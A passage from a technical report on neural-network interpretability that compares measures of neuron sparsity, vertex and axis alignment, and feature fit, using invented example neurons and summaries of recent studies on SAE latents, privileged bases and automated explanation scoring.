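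A small circuit implies little about lifetime sparsity. Neuron D's activation changes by 0.2 between its two levels, and A's changes by 0.875. If the next layer gave D a weight about 4.4 times as large, the two neurons would have the same effect and the same attribution score, although their Treves-Rolls ratios are 0.97 and 0.25. On sentence pairs that differ only in the feature, C would score zero because it never changes, and B, the sparsest of the four, would have no consistent score. By this test, A and D are useful and B and C are not, which describes the neurons' relation to this feature more accurately than any of the sparsity scores. But the test relies on sentence pairs that differ in a known feature, and it doesn't distinguish A's accurate values from D's inaccurate ones.

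Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat-tuned version of Llama answers questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. They varied the strength of one neuron in layer 23 across 50 such questions, and could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The neuron's label has a minus sign because its negative activations match its description, the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Anyone reading this neuron as a probability would have to reverse its sign before choosing a scale.

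## Measuring alignment with vertices and with neuron axes

The Treves-Rolls, Hoyer and Gini scores ignore scale, so they can't show whether a neuron's high values lie near 1 or near 0.1, which vertex alignment depends on. Axis alignment is a separate property that concerns single neurons as opposed to mixtures of them. With two neurons, for example, the point (1, 0) is a corner of the square of possible activations and also lies on the first neuron's axis. The point (1, 1) is also a corner, but it lies midway between the two axes, as far from them as any point in the square can be.

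### Closeness to the corners of the cube

Take a neuron whose activations *a* lie between 0 and 1. A simple measure of vertex alignment is the mean of $4a(1-a)$ over all inputs. The quantity is 0 when *a* is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 at *a* = 0.5. Neuron A outputs 0.9 on 20 inputs, which gives 0.36, and 0.025 on 80 inputs, which gives 0.0975, so its mean is 0.15. (For a calibrated neuron, a quarter of this mean equals the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.)

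Binary entropy has the same endpoints and the same peak, but a different curve between them:

$$H(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

The distance to the nearest corner is the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a* for a single neuron. For a layer of *n* neurons, we round every activation to 0 or 1 to find the nearest corner of the cube, and then measure the straight-line distance to it:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min(a_j,\,1-a_j)^2}$$

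When the four invented neurons output 0.9, 1, 0.2 and 0.6, the nearest corner is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the distance to it is 0.46, mostly because of neuron D. The largest possible distance is $\sqrt{n}/2$, which is 1 for four neurons and 16 for 1,024, so distances for layers of different sizes are comparable only after dividing each by its layer's maximum.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
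|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 4a(1−a) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Mean binary entropy | 0.23 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Mean distance to the nearest corner | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Variance as a share of its maximum | 0.77 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Dip (two-peak test) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Neuron B, which is unrelated to the feature, is perfectly vertex-aligned. Neuron D scores worst on the first three rows, even though it separates the inputs as well as neuron A does.

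The first two measures usually agree, but entropy penalises small departures from a corner more heavily. Suppose one neuron always outputs 0.025, and another outputs 0.5 on 12% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The constant neuron is closer to the corners by the mean of $4a(1-a)$ (0.10 against 0.12) but further away by entropy (0.17 against 0.12). Entropy is therefore the better choice if a faint activation on every input would be a problem.

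The constant neuron's good score points to a weakness of all three distance measures. If μ is the mean activation and σ² the variance, then

$$\text{mean of }4a(1-a)=4\left[\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2\right]$$

so the score can be low because the activations vary a lot or simply because their mean is close to 0 or 1. A neuron that always outputs the base rate of a feature present in 1% of inputs scores 0.04, better than A, although it never changes. The fourth row of the table corrects for this. For activations between 0 and 1, the variance can't exceed μ(1 − μ), and dividing by this maximum gives 0 for every constant neuron and 1 for every neuron that outputs both 0 and 1 and nothing else.

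A researcher can also test whether the histogram of activations has two peaks. Hartigan's dip test compares the cumulative distribution of the activations with that of the closest single-peaked distribution, and the dip is the largest gap between them. The researcher then checks whether the dip is larger than samples of the same size from a flat distribution would usually give. For a neuron with only two activation levels, the dip is half the share of inputs at the rarer level, so it is 0.10 for A, B and D. D gets the same dip with values of 0.4 and 0.6 as B does with 0 and 1 because the test ignores where the peaks are, so the researcher also needs a distance measure.

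The dip test also works poorly for rare features. A perfect detector that fires on 1% of inputs has a dip of only 0.005, which is smaller than the dip typically found in 1,000 samples from a uniform distribution. Many ReLU neurons also have an activation distribution with a spike at zero and a declining tail, which has only one peak no matter how well the neuron tracks its feature.

### Groups of values that sum to 1

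Some groups of units have values that are never negative and always sum to 1. The softmax function, which language models use to turn scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, produces such a group:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three units, the possible values form a triangle, and with four they form a tetrahedron. Both shapes are simplexes. Suppose three units stand for noun, verb and adjective, and the network has just read the word "light". After "turn on the", the values should lie close to the noun corner, which represents certainty that the word is a noun. With no context they might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a point well inside the triangle that represents a mixture of possibilities. Entropy again measures the distance from certainty. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of units gives 0 at a corner, 1 at the centre and 0.94 for "light" without context.

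Earlier researchers found that transformers represent probabilities this way when trained on sequences generated by a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves between hidden states and emits symbols along the way. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each state. The transformers' residual stream contained these probabilities as points in a simplex, with one corner for each hidden state. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model trained on ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance.

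The search started from 16,384 SAE latents for the residual stream at layer 20. Each latent has a decoder direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstruction when active. A clustering algorithm grouped latents whose directions lay close to a common low-dimensional subspace, once with 512 groups and once with 768. For each candidate group, Levinson summed the contributions of its active latents at every token, giving one point per token, and fitted AANet, a network that describes each point as a mixture of *K* extreme points. The mixture weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they give a position in a simplex whose corners are the extreme points. Levinson fitted *K* from 2 to 7 and looked for the value beyond which extra corners barely improved the fit, excluding *K* = 2 because a line segment is no different from an ordinary linear feature.

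Thirteen clusters of 4 to 26 latents passed this screening, eleven of them with three corners and two with four. As a control, Levinson sorted the latents into random groups of the same sizes as the real clusters, and three of these groups also passed. On a small transformer trained on data from five known hidden processes, the method had recovered all five, with an average R² (the share of variance that a prediction explains) of 0.61.

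A fitted triangle is weak evidence by itself, because latents that each cover a different part of some variable can also produce one. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. If a triangle is a tiling artifact, position inside it should have no predictive value beyond that of the most informative single latent. For the main test, Levinson therefore took the 50 next tokens whose log-probabilities varied most and used linear models to predict each log-probability, first from the simplex coordinates and then from each latent alone. A cluster passed if the coordinates achieved a higher R² than the best latent consistently enough across the 50 tokens. Levinson ran the test separately on points near the corners and points in the interior.

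Five of the thirteen clusters passed at least one of the two tests, and none of the three random groups passed either test. A caption in the paper mentions a random group that passes on interior points, but the results listed below it include no such group. Each percentage is the share of the 50 tokens for which the simplex coordinates did better.

| Cluster | Latents | Suggested meaning of the corners | Near corners | Interior |
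|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | Content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | Simple, formal and complex syntax | 100% | 58% |
| 512_504 | 22 | Function words, nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% |
| 512_471 | 10 | Simple, third-person formal and instructional text | 0% | 84% |
| 768_596 | 6 | Third, first and second person | 98% | 16% |

The interior column is more important for a probability reading because a specialised latent can already predict well near a corner. Inside the simplex, the exact mixture should matter if it represents a belief. Four clusters passed in the interior, though the result for 512_229 (*p* = 0.003) would not remain significant under a strict correction for testing thirteen clusters twice.

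The comparison also favours the simplex, because a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers while a single latent provides one. Two unrelated features could therefore outperform the best latent even if they did not represent a belief. For triangles, a comparison with the best pair of latents would be fairer. The *p*-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, also overstate the evidence, because they are calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, although all 50 predictions use the same text positions.

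Cluster 768_596 has the most appealing interpretation. When Levinson pushed the model's activations toward its corners, the resulting text matched the intended descriptions more often than for any other cluster. The margin over random groups was small, with a score of 0.419 compared with 0.150 to 0.358. But position inside the triangle predicted nothing, as the coordinates there had an average R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best latent. Cluster 512_181 was the only one whose coordinates did better for all 50 tokens in both tests, but the descriptions of its corners were inconsistent, and Levinson concedes that it may combine several overlapping distinctions. The results are decent evidence that some groups of latents carry joint information. Levinson describes them as preliminary and doesn't claim that they confirm a probability distribution over hidden states.

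Even a group of units that always sat exactly at the corners would be a poor candidate for probabilities, because ambiguous inputs require values elsewhere. If the context leaves a 60% chance of a noun and a 40% chance of a verb, the right point lies on the edge between those two corners. The same holds for the cube. Neuron A's only input misses some dogs and raises some false alarms, and no calibrated neuron with just this evidence can score below 0.15 on the mean of $4a(1-a)$. Doubling A's weight and bias makes it overconfident, yet improves the score to 0.01 without adding any evidence. The right amount of vertex alignment therefore depends on how informative the available evidence is, which can't be determined from the activations alone. Values away from the corners don't guarantee well-judged uncertainty either, as neuron D's 0.4 and 0.6 show.

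### Kurtosis and random rotation

Tests of axis alignment don't require activations between 0 and 1. One common statistic is kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values:

$$K=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Many researchers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, so it helps to check which version a paper uses.

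If exactly one of 100 neurons is active on an input, the activations form a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and 99 zeros, and their kurtosis is 98. Multiplying this vector by a random orthogonal matrix rotates it at random. Each new coordinate mixes all the old ones, so the activity spreads over all 100 coordinates. Their values look roughly like draws from a normal distribution, and the kurtosis drops to about 3.

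Rotation is a good control because it preserves the length of every activation vector and the distance between any two of them. Any drop in a score under rotation must therefore come from the change of axes. If a layer's kurtosis is no higher than that of its rotated copies, single neurons are no more special by this measure than random mixtures of neurons.

Kurtosis is easy to mistake for a measure of vertex alignment, since the one-hot vector is also a corner of the cube. Applied to one neuron across many inputs, it behaves quite differently. For a neuron that outputs only 0 and 1 and is active on a share *p* of inputs,

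$$K=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-3$$

The kurtosis is 98 at *p* = 0.01. At *p* = 0.5 it is 1, the lowest value possible for any set of numbers, even though the neuron's activation is always at a corner. Kurtosis therefore gives high scores to neurons that are rarely active. An on-off neuron that is active on about 21% of inputs has a kurtosis of 3, the same as a normal distribution. Neurons A, B and D all score 3.25 because shifting or rescaling activations doesn't change their kurtosis. Kurtosis is undefined for neuron C because its activation never varies.

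### What makes some axes special

We can expect individual neurons to matter in most layers because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations first would change what it computes. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, a set of directions that the network's operations single out. The residual stream has no such function acting on it, so in theory its coordinates should be arbitrary.

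In practice they are not, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They ruled out two possible causes: layer normalisation (which rescales the residual stream) and the rounding of numbers in computer arithmetic. Their provisional explanation was Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so unlike plain gradient descent, it would take different steps in a rotated coordinate system.

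Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training identical models with 12 million parameters on a set of simple stories. Excess kurtosis rose to over 100 under Adam but stayed close to 0 throughout under stochastic gradient descent with momentum. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis, at least in small models. The high kurtosis came from outlier channels, a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest. A privileged axis need not be interpretable, because a coordinate that is huge on every input would raise the kurtosis of every row without representing any feature.

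### The Spotlight Resonance Method

Kurtosis summarizes a distribution in one number. Bird (2025) proposes a more direct way to see whether activation vectors gather around particular directions in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*. The name comes from an analogy with a beam of light turning in a dusty room, where the number of lit particles rises and falls if dust has collected in the corners.

The procedure is as follows.

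1. Choose the directions to test. For ordinary neurons with a function such as tanh, which outputs values between −1 and 1, they are the positive and negative directions of each neuron's axis.
2. Take two of these directions, $b_\alpha$ and $b_\beta$. Together they define a plane through the origin.
3. Construct the matrix $R(\theta)$ that rotates vectors within this plane by an angle θ. Bird obtains it by taking the matrix exponential of $b_\alpha b_\beta^T-b_\beta b_\alpha^T$, scaled so that θ = 2π is one full turn.
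4. Scale every recorded activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
5. Point the spotlight along $R(\theta)b_\alpha$ and calculate the share of activation vectors inside its cone, which are those whose dot product with the spotlight's direction is at least ε.
6. Repeat this for a full turn of θ and for every pair of directions, and plot the share against θ.

In symbols, with $\hat d$ for a vector of length 1 and *D* for the set of recorded vectors, the plotted share is

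$$f(\theta)=\frac{\#\{d\in D:\ \hat d^{\,T}R(\theta)\,b_\alpha\ge\varepsilon\}}{\# D}$$

With ε = 0.9, the cone includes everything within 26 degrees of its centre. Activations that align with two neurons' axes produce peaks at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Peaks halfway between these angles mean that the activations avoid the axes, which Bird calls anti-alignment. A flat line means that the axes have no special role. For comparison, Bird runs the same procedure on the basis directions themselves to show what perfect alignment would look like.

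Bird's experiments used small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, trained on handwritten digits or small photographs. As a control, Bird designed versions of tanh that act along "privileged" directions rotated away from the neurons' axes. In a network with 10 neurons and 20 privileged directions, the trained activations showed a clear signal along the privileged directions, none along random ones, and only a small, irregular peak along the neurons' axes. In the main example, which had 24 neurons and 48 privileged directions, the pattern appeared only after training. That network applied no activation function before the recorded layer, so the function's limits could not have forced the activations into this shape. Bird concludes that activations align with neurons because designers apply the activation function neuron by neuron, and these experiments support that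 well for networks of this kind.

Some planes in a larger network showed anti-alignment instead. Bird suggests that this might increase capacity, because *n* neurons have only 2*n* axis directions but the cube has 2ⁿ corners (20 against 1,024 for 10 neurons). This explanation is doubtful because, with the spotlight set to ε = 0.8, a vector enters the cone only if at least 64% of its squared length lies in the plane of the two chosen directions. A vector with all ten neurons equally active has only 20% there. The anti-aligned vectors must therefore have had most of their activity in two directions, and there are only 180 ways to choose two of ten axes with a sign for each.

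The researcher also has some freedom in choosing ε. In a few networks, Bird found a signal only after lowering ε to about 0.7, and in one case to 0.6, a value at which even an untrained network showed regular peaks. Fixing ε in advance, or reporting results for several values, would make the method more convincing. The method is also hard to apply to large layers, since a layer of 4,096 neurons has more than 8 million pairs of axes.

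Bird also used hand-picked planes to interpret individual directions. One direction responded negatively to ships and aeroplanes and positively to frogs and horses, which Bird interprets as the presence of woodland and the absence of sky and water. Bird calls these interpretations subjective, and made them without labels for woodland or sky.

### Partly privileged axes in language models

Random rotation can be used to study the same question in large models. In the most thorough study so far, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examined 12 language models from six families, including three that use the Mamba architecture instead of a transformer. They recorded the coordinates of the residual stream, which they call units, rather than MLP neurons.

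Their score requires an external target to compare the model with, such as a second model's activations. For each unit of the target, they found the single unit in the first model whose activations correlated with it most strongly, positively or negatively, across a set of training sentences. They then measured each matched pair's correlation on new sentences and averaged over all target units. They repeated this after randomly rotating the first model's activations. Finally, they used gradient descent to find the rotation that gave the highest score, as an estimate of how well any choice of axes could do.

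When the target was another language model, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The difference of 0.021 is small, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. Random rotation also reduced the correlation when the target was brain activity in people who had read the same sentences in a scanner. The correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, with a drop for every model in both.

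The third kind of target is the closest to the features this report is about. These targets included whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a made-up word had the right ending, and how pleasant people found a word's meaning.

| Target | Average advantage of the original axes | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Endings of made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
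| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The best rotation did much better than the original axes for every model and every target. A single rotation shared by all the feature tasks did about as well as separate ones, with average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78, so the improvement does not come only from tailoring the axes to each task. Better axes for these features therefore exist, but training did not align them with single units. The original axes are described as "partially canonical" because they are not arbitrary, but most of the structure related to these features lies along other directions.

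To find out what is special about the original axes, de Varda and colleagues trained linear models to predict each feature from all the units and calculated the kurtosis of the resulting weights. In every model it was higher with the original axes than with rotated ones, so the prediction relied on fewer units. They also followed one of the six families, Pythia, through training at five model sizes, comparing pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. The advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 at the start, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end, with most of the increase coming late in training. Most of the effect therefore comes from learning, with little from the architecture.

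These results justify looking at single units, but they don't guarantee that the units are interpretable. As de Varda and colleagues point out, a unit on a privileged axis can still respond to several features. Correlation also ignores scale, so neurons A and D both have a correlation of 0.875 with the dog feature. Comparing activations with an external target does reveal the problem with neuron B, which scored best on the vertex measures but has a correlation of 0 with the dog feature.

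### Rotating a neuron's weights

If a neuron's own axis mixes several features, a better direction may lie close to it. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) look for such directions with a method called ROTATE, which uses a neuron's weights rather than recorded activations.

An MLP neuron adds its output vector **w** to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Multiplying **w** by the matrix **U** that a language model uses to score next tokens gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The excess kurtosis of these scores is high if a few are very large and the rest are close to zero. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in one model and 95%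 in another.

ROTATE searches for a rotated vector **v** that has a high kurtosis but stays close to the original **w**. It minimises

$$-\lambda\log\big(1+K(\mathbf v\mathbf U)\big)+1-\cos(\mathbf v,\mathbf w)$$

where *K* is excess kurtosis, cos(**v**, **w**) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. After finding one vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times in total. Without the masking, it kept finding nearly the same channel. It can also split the weights through which a neuron reads its input.

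The method has to exclude "glitch tokens", which appeared so rarely in training that their weights have extreme values. Here too, an outlier can look like a clean feature, because these tokens produce a very high kurtosis and the search tends to select them, even though the resulting direction is meaningless.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Llama 3.1 8B and two in Gemma 2 2B. The faithfulness score is the share of channels for which texts matching the channel's description activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts. A language model wrote both kinds of text. To test completeness, they showed a language model a text that strongly activated the neuron and asked it to pick the right channel description out of five. The comparison method selected SAE latents that aligned with the neuron's weights.

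| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Best SAE version | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | Best SAE version | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

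ROTATE performed best in every layer. However, Avrahamy and colleagues had to adapt the SAEs, which were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, to a different task. In the Gemma layers, more than half of the channels still failed the faithfulness test.

The researchers also removed single channels from a neuron's weights. When they removed a channel from the output vector and had the model put the remaining vector into words, that channel's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different channel made them appear 14% to 24% more often on average. On the input side, removing a channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on others. Part of this input-side effect follows from the method, because the researchers had assigned each text to the channel it overlapped with most. The output-side result is therefore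 better evidence that a single neuron combines several separable functions.

The kurtosis in ROTATE describes which tokens a neuron promotes and doesn't depend on when the neuron fires. If neuron B's output vector promoted only words for dogs, its vocabulary kurtosis would be high and its single channel would be easy to describe. But the neuron would still fire on a fifth of the photographs with dogs and a fifth of those without.

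## Choosing the feature a neuron is tested against

A researcher has to name a feature before testing whether a neuron is calibrated, because a probability is always the probability of something. The choice of feature can decide the result. Suppose a neuron receives 100 photographs, of which 20 show a dog, 20 others show a car and 60 show neither. It outputs 1 on the 40 photographs with a dog or a car and 0 on the rest. Its activation is perfect as a probability of "dog or car" but badly wrong as a probability of "dog", because only half of the photographs that receive a 1 contain a dog.

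Testing a neuron against a feature requires pairing its activation on each input with a label, which is 1 if the input contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. People may label the inputs, or a language model may describe what the neuron responds to and then use that description to label them. Some tests skip the description and check only whether an evaluator can recognise which inputs activate the neuron.

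### Scores of fit

Several common scores measure how well the two columns match. Call a neuron active on an input if its activation is above some threshold. Precision is the share of active inputs that contain the feature, and recall is the share of inputs with the feature on which the neuron is active. If the neuron is active on *a* inputs, the feature is present in *f*, and both are true of *h*, then

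$$\text{precision}=\frac{h}{a},\quad \text{recall}=\frac{h}{f},\quad F_1=\frac{2h}{a+f},\quad \text{IoU}=\frac{h}{a+f-h}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The two always rank neurons in the same order, because F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

Correlation and class selectivity need no threshold. Let $\mu_1$ be the neuron's mean activation on inputs with the feature, $\mu_0$ its mean on the others, σ the standard deviation of all its activations and *p* the base rate. Then

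$$\text{correlation}=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma},\qquad \text{class selectivity}=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\mu_1+\mu_0}$$

The table scores all five neurons against "dog", with a threshold of 0.5 for the first four rows.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Dog-or-car neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.20 | undefined | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
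| IoU | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0 | undefined | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Class selectivity | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Neuron B does badly on every score. A and D differ only in class selectivity, which is low for D because its constant 0.4 inflates the denominator. Class selectivity still doesn't test calibration, since dividing all of A's activations by ten would leave A's score at 0.89. The last neuron would get 1 on every score if it were tested against "dog or car".

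Real neurons can produce much larger disagreements. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. Unit 1199 in the layer fc6 is a Monarch butterfly detector by two popular measures. Its precision was 0.98, since 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed Monarchs, and its class selectivity was 0.92. But those 59 photographs were 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and another 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

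Precision on the top 60 photographs doesn't count any photographs ranked below them. Class selectivity compares average activations, and almost 600,000 photographs with an activation of exactly zero pulled down the average for the other classes. More than 120,000 photographs activated the unit, but at most 1,169 of them were Monarchs.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall minus the share of non-Monarch photographs that activate the unit above the threshold. The unit reached 0.82, but about 99% of the photographs above that threshold did not show a Monarch. Only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced far more false alarms than hits.

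Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their evidence is good for objects that are the network's own output classes. The unit may still have a feature, and they suggest that it responds to some unknown property that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. It might score much better against labels for that property.

### Halving and doubling the labels

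A useful score should fall when the labels are wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checked whether 18 metrics do this by corrupting correct labels in two ways. The missing labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels has about doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad.

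Oikarinen and colleagues used real neurons from vision and language models and simulated neurons that matched their feature perfectly. A metric passed if damaging the labels lowered the score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell. They treat the description as a prediction of the neuron, so their "precision" is the table's "recall" and vice versa.

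| Metric | Labels halved | Labels doubled | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC, label predicting activity | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| AUROC, activation predicting label | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
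| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. AUROC is the chance that a random input with the feature has a higher activation than a random input without it, counting ties as half.

Most of the failures come from rare features. A perfect detector of a feature that occurs in one input in 1,000 has an AUROC of 1 when the labels are correct. When half of the positive labels are missing, its AUROC is still about 0.99975, because the active inputs that now count as mistakes are very few compared with the inputs where the detector is correctly inactive. F1 ignores those inactive inputs, so it drops from 1 to 0.67.

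Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement. In another comparison, they used neurons with a known function, such as the output neuron for an image class, and measured how reliably each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest at 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, F1 and IoU at 0.81, and precision at 0.67. Cosine similarity has a separate weakness, because adding a constant to a neuron's activations can change it a lot. Correlation is therefore the best single choice for finding a neuron's feature, although it can't distinguish A from D.

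### Labels from annotated datasets

Annotated datasets make it easy to search for a neuron's feature by comparing the neuron with every annotated concept and keeping the best match. Network Dissection, a method for vision models, does this with 60,000 images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to over a thousand concepts. It compares the marked region with the region where a unit is active and accepts a match if their intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 0.04. For two regions of equal size, this requires an overlap of about 8% of each region. When Gale and colleagues examined three units with the highest IoU for "bus", none reached the precision of 0.75 that earlier researchers had required of an object detector.

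The best match can also be good by chance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that even an untrained SAE matches annotated concepts better when it has more latents, since there are more candidates to choose from. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score. Their SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 latents and decomposed the representations of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. The annotations covered 312 attributes in bird photographs, such as belly pattern, and objects in everyday scenes.

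Klotz and colleagues first looked for the single latent with the highest F1 for each concept, counting every activation above zero as active. (With that cutoff, neuron A would be active on all 100 inputs and its F1 would fall to 0.33.) One concept may be spread over several latents, though, with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. They therefore also built groups of up to three latents:

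1. Choose the latent that best matches the concept's labels.
2. Remove the labelled inputs on which this latent is active, and choose the latent that best matches the remaining labels.
3. Treat the group as active whenever any of its latents is, and stop when another latent no longer improves the F1 of the group.

Groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents did for all four SAE designs. But the groups scored well below classifiers that Klotz and colleagues trained on the same representations using the labels, so the latents recovered only part of the available information.

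A match can also result from things that occur together. If most photographs of umbrellas show rain, a rain detector will look like an umbrella detector. Klotz and colleagues tested for this with pairs of images that differ in one concept. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, or removed one type of object from a scene. A classifier and then a person checked the edits. Latents that match the added concept should switch on, and latents that match the removed one should switch off:

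$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Each Δ is the average change in whether the matched group is active, so a group that always switches off when its concept disappears has a Δ of −1. For the scenes, the edits only remove objects, so the first term is zero and a perfect score is 1.

The score was close to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, as it should be. Among trained SAEs, those that matched the annotations better did not always respond better to edits. In the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, larger SAEs matched the bird annotations better, but TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply as size increased. Across all the SAEs tested on scenes, the correlation between the two scores was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. This is strong evidence that a good match to the annotations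 doesn't guarantee a good response to edits, though the best SAE size may differ for other models and annotations.

Editing images doesn't solve the problem of the dog-or-car neuron. If a researcher removes the dog from each of its 20 dog photographs, the neuron goes from 1 to 0 every time and gets a perfect score for "dog". The researcher would have to add cars to discover that it responds to cars too. Annotations also limit the search to concepts that someone thought of, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that poor annotations make both of their scores unreliable.

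### Descriptions written by a language model

Few datasets label every token with the thousands of properties that a language model's neurons might respond to, so researchers usually have another language model propose the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) divides this automated interpretability scoring into three stages. First, a model reads texts that activate a unit and writes a description. Next, a model uses the description to make predictions. Finally, the researcher combines the scores of many units.

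There are three common ways to score a description:

- In simulation, the scoring model predicts the unit's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
- In detection, it reads a whole text and judges whether the unit is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether these tokens fit the description.

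(Other methods describe a unit by its effect on the model's output.)

One common error is a description that is too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". The texts that activate it all contain "Tom", so a model may describe it as responding to that name. The description then gets a perfect score unless the test includes "Tom" without "Hello". In an informal check, language models turned descriptions into search patterns, which the researchers compared with the latents' activity. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. Adding near misses to the test texts would expose such errors.

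How researchers build the test can also give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. The activating texts were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, with activating and non-activating texts weighted equally. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

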